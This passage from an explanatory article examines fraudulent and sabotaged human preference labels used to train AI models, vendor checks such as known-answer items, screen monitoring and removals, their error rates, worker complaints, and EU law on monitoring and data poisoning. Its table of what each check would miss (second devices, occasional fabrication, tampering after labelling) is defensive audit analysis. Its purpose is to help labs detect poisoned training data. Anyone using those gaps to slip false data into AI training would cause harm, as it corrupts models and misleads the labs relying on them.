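Known-answer items should catch this kind of sabotage quickly if the annotator does it on every comparison. Suppose honest annotators match 92% of clear items, and a saboteur reverses half of the choices and makes the other half at random. The saboteur will match 8% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 29% overall. A vendor that flags anyone who matches six or fewer of ten items will catch this saboteur 99% of the time and flag 0.6% of honest annotators. A saboteur who does this on only one comparison in five will match 79%, so the vendor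 will need about 160 items for similar error rates.

None of the clues that reviewers look for on the OpenAI projects would help here, because the contractor may well have worked at an ordinary pace, on a verified account, without a chatbot.

### Watching the screen

Some vendors record annotators' screens. Mercor uses Insightful, and Outlier has its own tool for some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's notice to contributors, dated August 19, 2026. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and private messages. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, unless an exception applies, such as when it has selected an image for an investigation. The tool doesn't record the webcam or the microphone.

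Screenshots taken once a minute are likely to catch a repeated habit but will usually miss a single lapse. If an annotator has a chatbot on screen for ten seconds during each comparison, there is a one-in-six chance each time that a screenshot shows it. Over 20 comparisons, the chance of at least one such screenshot is 97%. Screenshots could also show that an annotator never scrolled down to the second answer. They can't show what happens away from that screen, or whether an annotator who looked at both answers gave an honest opinion.

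Under the notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image can be enough. This is risky because the tool takes so many images: 60,000 a year for an annotator who works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks. If the software wrongly flags one in 100,000 honest images as a severe violation, this annotator has a 45% chance of a false alarm within the year. Requiring several images from different days, or having a person check the image before anyone loses pay, would greatly reduce that risk.

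### Removal and acceptance by the lab

Vendors usually remove people they catch, but removal only prevents future labels. Someone who submits 1,000 labels a week for six weeks before being removed leaves 6,000 behind. In its statement to Cox, Mercor addressed removing the person but did not mention the person's earlier work. To drop the right labels, a lab would need the vendor to report each removal, with the account's pseudonym and the dates in question.

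A lab's own checks matter because the vendor doesn't control them. Published examples are mostly modest or old, such as Anthropic's 2022 spot checks of annotators' writing. Lambert's advice to expect to discard more data from early batches implies that labs inspect deliveries and reject some of the data.

The table shows what each layer could catch if people carried it out well, and where the public evidence for it comes from.

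| Layer | Main evidence | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Scale's policy, Outlier's statement | Duplicate accounts, some rented ones | Anything the verified person does |
| Qualification test | Researchers' papers, former workers | People who can't do the task | People who pass and then stop trying |
| Reviewers | Leaked instructions, workers | Copied explanations, obvious nonsense | Copied choices, sabotage on close comparisons |
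| Screen monitoring | Outlier's notice, workers | A chatbot on the screen, answers nobody opened | A second device, deliberate wrong choices |
| Removal | Workers, Mercor's statement | Further labels from the same account | Labels already delivered |
| Lab's acceptance checks | Researchers' papers, Lambert | Random or reversed labels, some tampering | Occasional fabrication, small targeted changes |

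Only the last row covers changes made after the annotator chose a label. A vendor's reviewers and monitoring tools all focus on the annotators, so they offer little protection against a dishonest manager or an intruder in the vendor's database.

### Who audits the auditor

A label vendor has mixed incentives to look for false labels. If the lab finds them first, the vendor may lose the customer. But the vendor has to replace each label it rejects, often after paying for it, and managers on a tight schedule may prefer not to look. Managers at Op4G and Slice MR, who should have been catching invented survey responses, paid people to produce them.

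Neither Mercor's statement to Cox nor Scale's to Inc. included an error rate, so the statements don't show how well the companies' checks work. A lab needs to know what share of cheats a vendor catches and what share of honest annotators it wrongly accuses. The number of annotators removed doesn't provide either figure. A vendor that dismissed 500 may have caught nearly every cheat or one in ten, and some of the 500 may have been honest.

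A lab can use test accounts to measure how often a vendor catches fabricated labels, provided the contract allows it and the vendor's reviewers don't know which accounts are tests. Suppose lab employees click at random on 20 accounts and the vendor catches 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. That interval is too wide to compare two good vendors, but the test would identify a vendor that catches almost nobody. Employees can also submit a chatbot's choices to test whether the vendor detects copied labels. The lab should delete all test labels before training.

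Measuring false accusations takes more work because they should be rare. The lab needs annotators whose honesty it can vouch for, such as its own staff working under observation. If the vendor reviews 300 of their accounts and flags none, the lab can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1%. With only 30 accounts and no flags, the rate could still be almost 10%. These annotators should also resemble the vendor's workforce. A test using only native English speakers wouldn't show whether reviewers mistake careful second-language English for a chatbot's.

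Reviewers need testing too. The vendor could mix in a few submissions known to be genuine or fabricated, then measure how often each reviewer misses the fabricated ones and flags the genuine ones. This would show whether a reviewer who flags many submissions is good at spotting fabrication or just too quick to suspect it.

### What workers say about the checks

False positives mostly harm honest annotators. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the files Scale left open to anyone with the link included records of workers it had banned by mistake. Scale had evidently discovered those errors, so the records wouldn't include workers it had wrongly banned and never reinstated. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reports complaints about opaque dismissals on other companies' projects.

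Vendors' secrecy about how they detect cheating makes their mistakes harder to correct. An annotator who is told only that the work lacks "authenticity" can't point out that the suspicious phrase came from the project's own instructions. But secrecy also hinders some cheats. The manager in Kenya who lost 40 accounts couldn't adapt without knowing how they had been detected. A vendor could keep most of that advantage and be fairer by telling an accused annotator which tasks it doubts, without listing the clues, and having someone other than the original reviewer consider the reply.

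Working conditions can also cause the behavior that the checks treat as suspicious. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) covers a report on Outlier by two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, who interviewed 35 people. Interviewees said that tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes and that anyone who ran over received half pay. A former worker under the pseudonym Clara told IrpiMedia that she finished each task as fast as she could so that others wouldn't take the next one. A vendor that pays people to hurry and treats speed as a sign of cheating will accuse some people for working as the pay scheme encouraged.

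American workers describe similar pressure. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to work accurately. Some 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Both organizations campaign for better conditions, and 160 volunteers may not represent the whole workforce. Still, if even half of that 87% is right, a good share of bad labels comes from people who are trying, and a vendor would improve those labels more by allowing extra time than by adding surveillance.

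### The complaints against Scale

On October 27, 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Each complaint is on behalf of one freelancer on Outlier, which noyb says has more than 900,000. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money.

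Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, lists the three grievances: tracking software on workers' devices, repeated face checks through Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. Some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). DiPLab and Reversing.Works counted 16 tracking tools in their report, while Reuters found references to as many as 19 in the filings.

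No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Rijo explains that because Scale has no main office in the EU, no single lead authority handles them, so regulators in the four countries could reach different conclusions.

Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It said it needs its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves on projects that use it.

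There is a good case for some of this monitoring. AlgorithmWatch found people openly trading accounts, and a vendor that never checks identities can't know whether the attorney it pays is an attorney. Vendors also need a record of hours to pay hourly workers. Process evidence can protect honest annotators too. Tests based on agreement put people with unusual tastes under suspicion, and a recording that shows someone reading both answers could clear them. Outlier's seven-day deletion limits this benefit because the images may be gone by the time a banned worker appeals. Keeping them longer would help with appeals but reduce privacy.

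This argument covers only some of the practices in the complaints. A face check helps detect a rented account, and a log of cursor movements might help detect random clicking. It is hard to see how a TikTok or LinkedIn tracker helps with either. Scale's policy describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which is unrelated to label quality.

Monitoring also creates records that someone can steal, including biometric data, which people can't change after a breach as they would a password. The breach at Mercor exposed contractors' biometric data and computer screenshots, and the company faces at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*.

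### What contracts and the law require

Public contract terms mostly bind the workers, for example by forbidding them to use language models or name the lab. Some terms also limit what workers can do about a mistake. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil report that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

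To audit a vendor properly, a lab would need different contract terms, including a stable pseudonym for each annotator, notice of every removal, permission to run test accounts, and the right to reject labels that later prove false or get a refund for them. A promise to use "industry best practices" would be much harder to enforce.

Ordinary fraud law already applies to the worst cases. The U.S. prosecutions over Op4G and Slice MR are for wire fraud, and a vendor that knowingly sold invented preference labels could presumably face the same charge. Because fraud requires intent, the law is less useful against a vendor that was only careless.

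Much of the European law relevant to auditing protects annotators. *Data Laws at Work* (Yale Law Journal, 2025) singles out three EU laws that give digital rights to platform workers: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act.

The GDPR requires a legal ground for collecting personal data. Scale emphasizes consent in public, but Popular AI points out that Outlier's notice on screen monitoring relies on the company's "legitimate interests" instead, which a regulator must weigh against the worker's rights. Contributors may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. The GDPR demands an additional ground, such as explicit consent, when a company uses biometric data such as face measurements to identify people, and regulators doubt that consent is free when somebody's income depends on it. Scale's policy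 does mention an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances", though.

The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their data, normally within a month. For a banned annotator, this may be the only way to find out what the platform recorded. The unanswered requests in noyb's complaints therefore matter for label quality as well as privacy, because a vendor that never hears banned annotators' accounts can't learn how often its bans are mistaken.

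The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform to give written reasons. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to turn these rules into national law. The rules seem likely to apply to a platform like Outlier for work done in the EU. If they do, automatically suspending a worker over a single screenshot would break them. A rule against telling contractors why a reviewer suspects them of using AI would also be difficult to defend once the suspicion led to a ban. Courts haven't yet had to decide how specific the reasons must be, and a list of disputed tasks might be enough.

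The AI Act deals directly with false training data by requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Systems that screen job applicants are high-risk, for example, but general chatbots aren't automatically included. The category also covers software that monitors workers' performance or helps decide whom to dismiss, so a vendor's tool for catching annotators who cheat could fall under the same rules as the models trained on the vendor's labels.

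Separately, the EU AI Act already requires companies that make general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to show this to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act doesn't set a maximum share of false labels or prescribe a test for finding them, so a lab could meet this requirement by accurately describing a weak audit.
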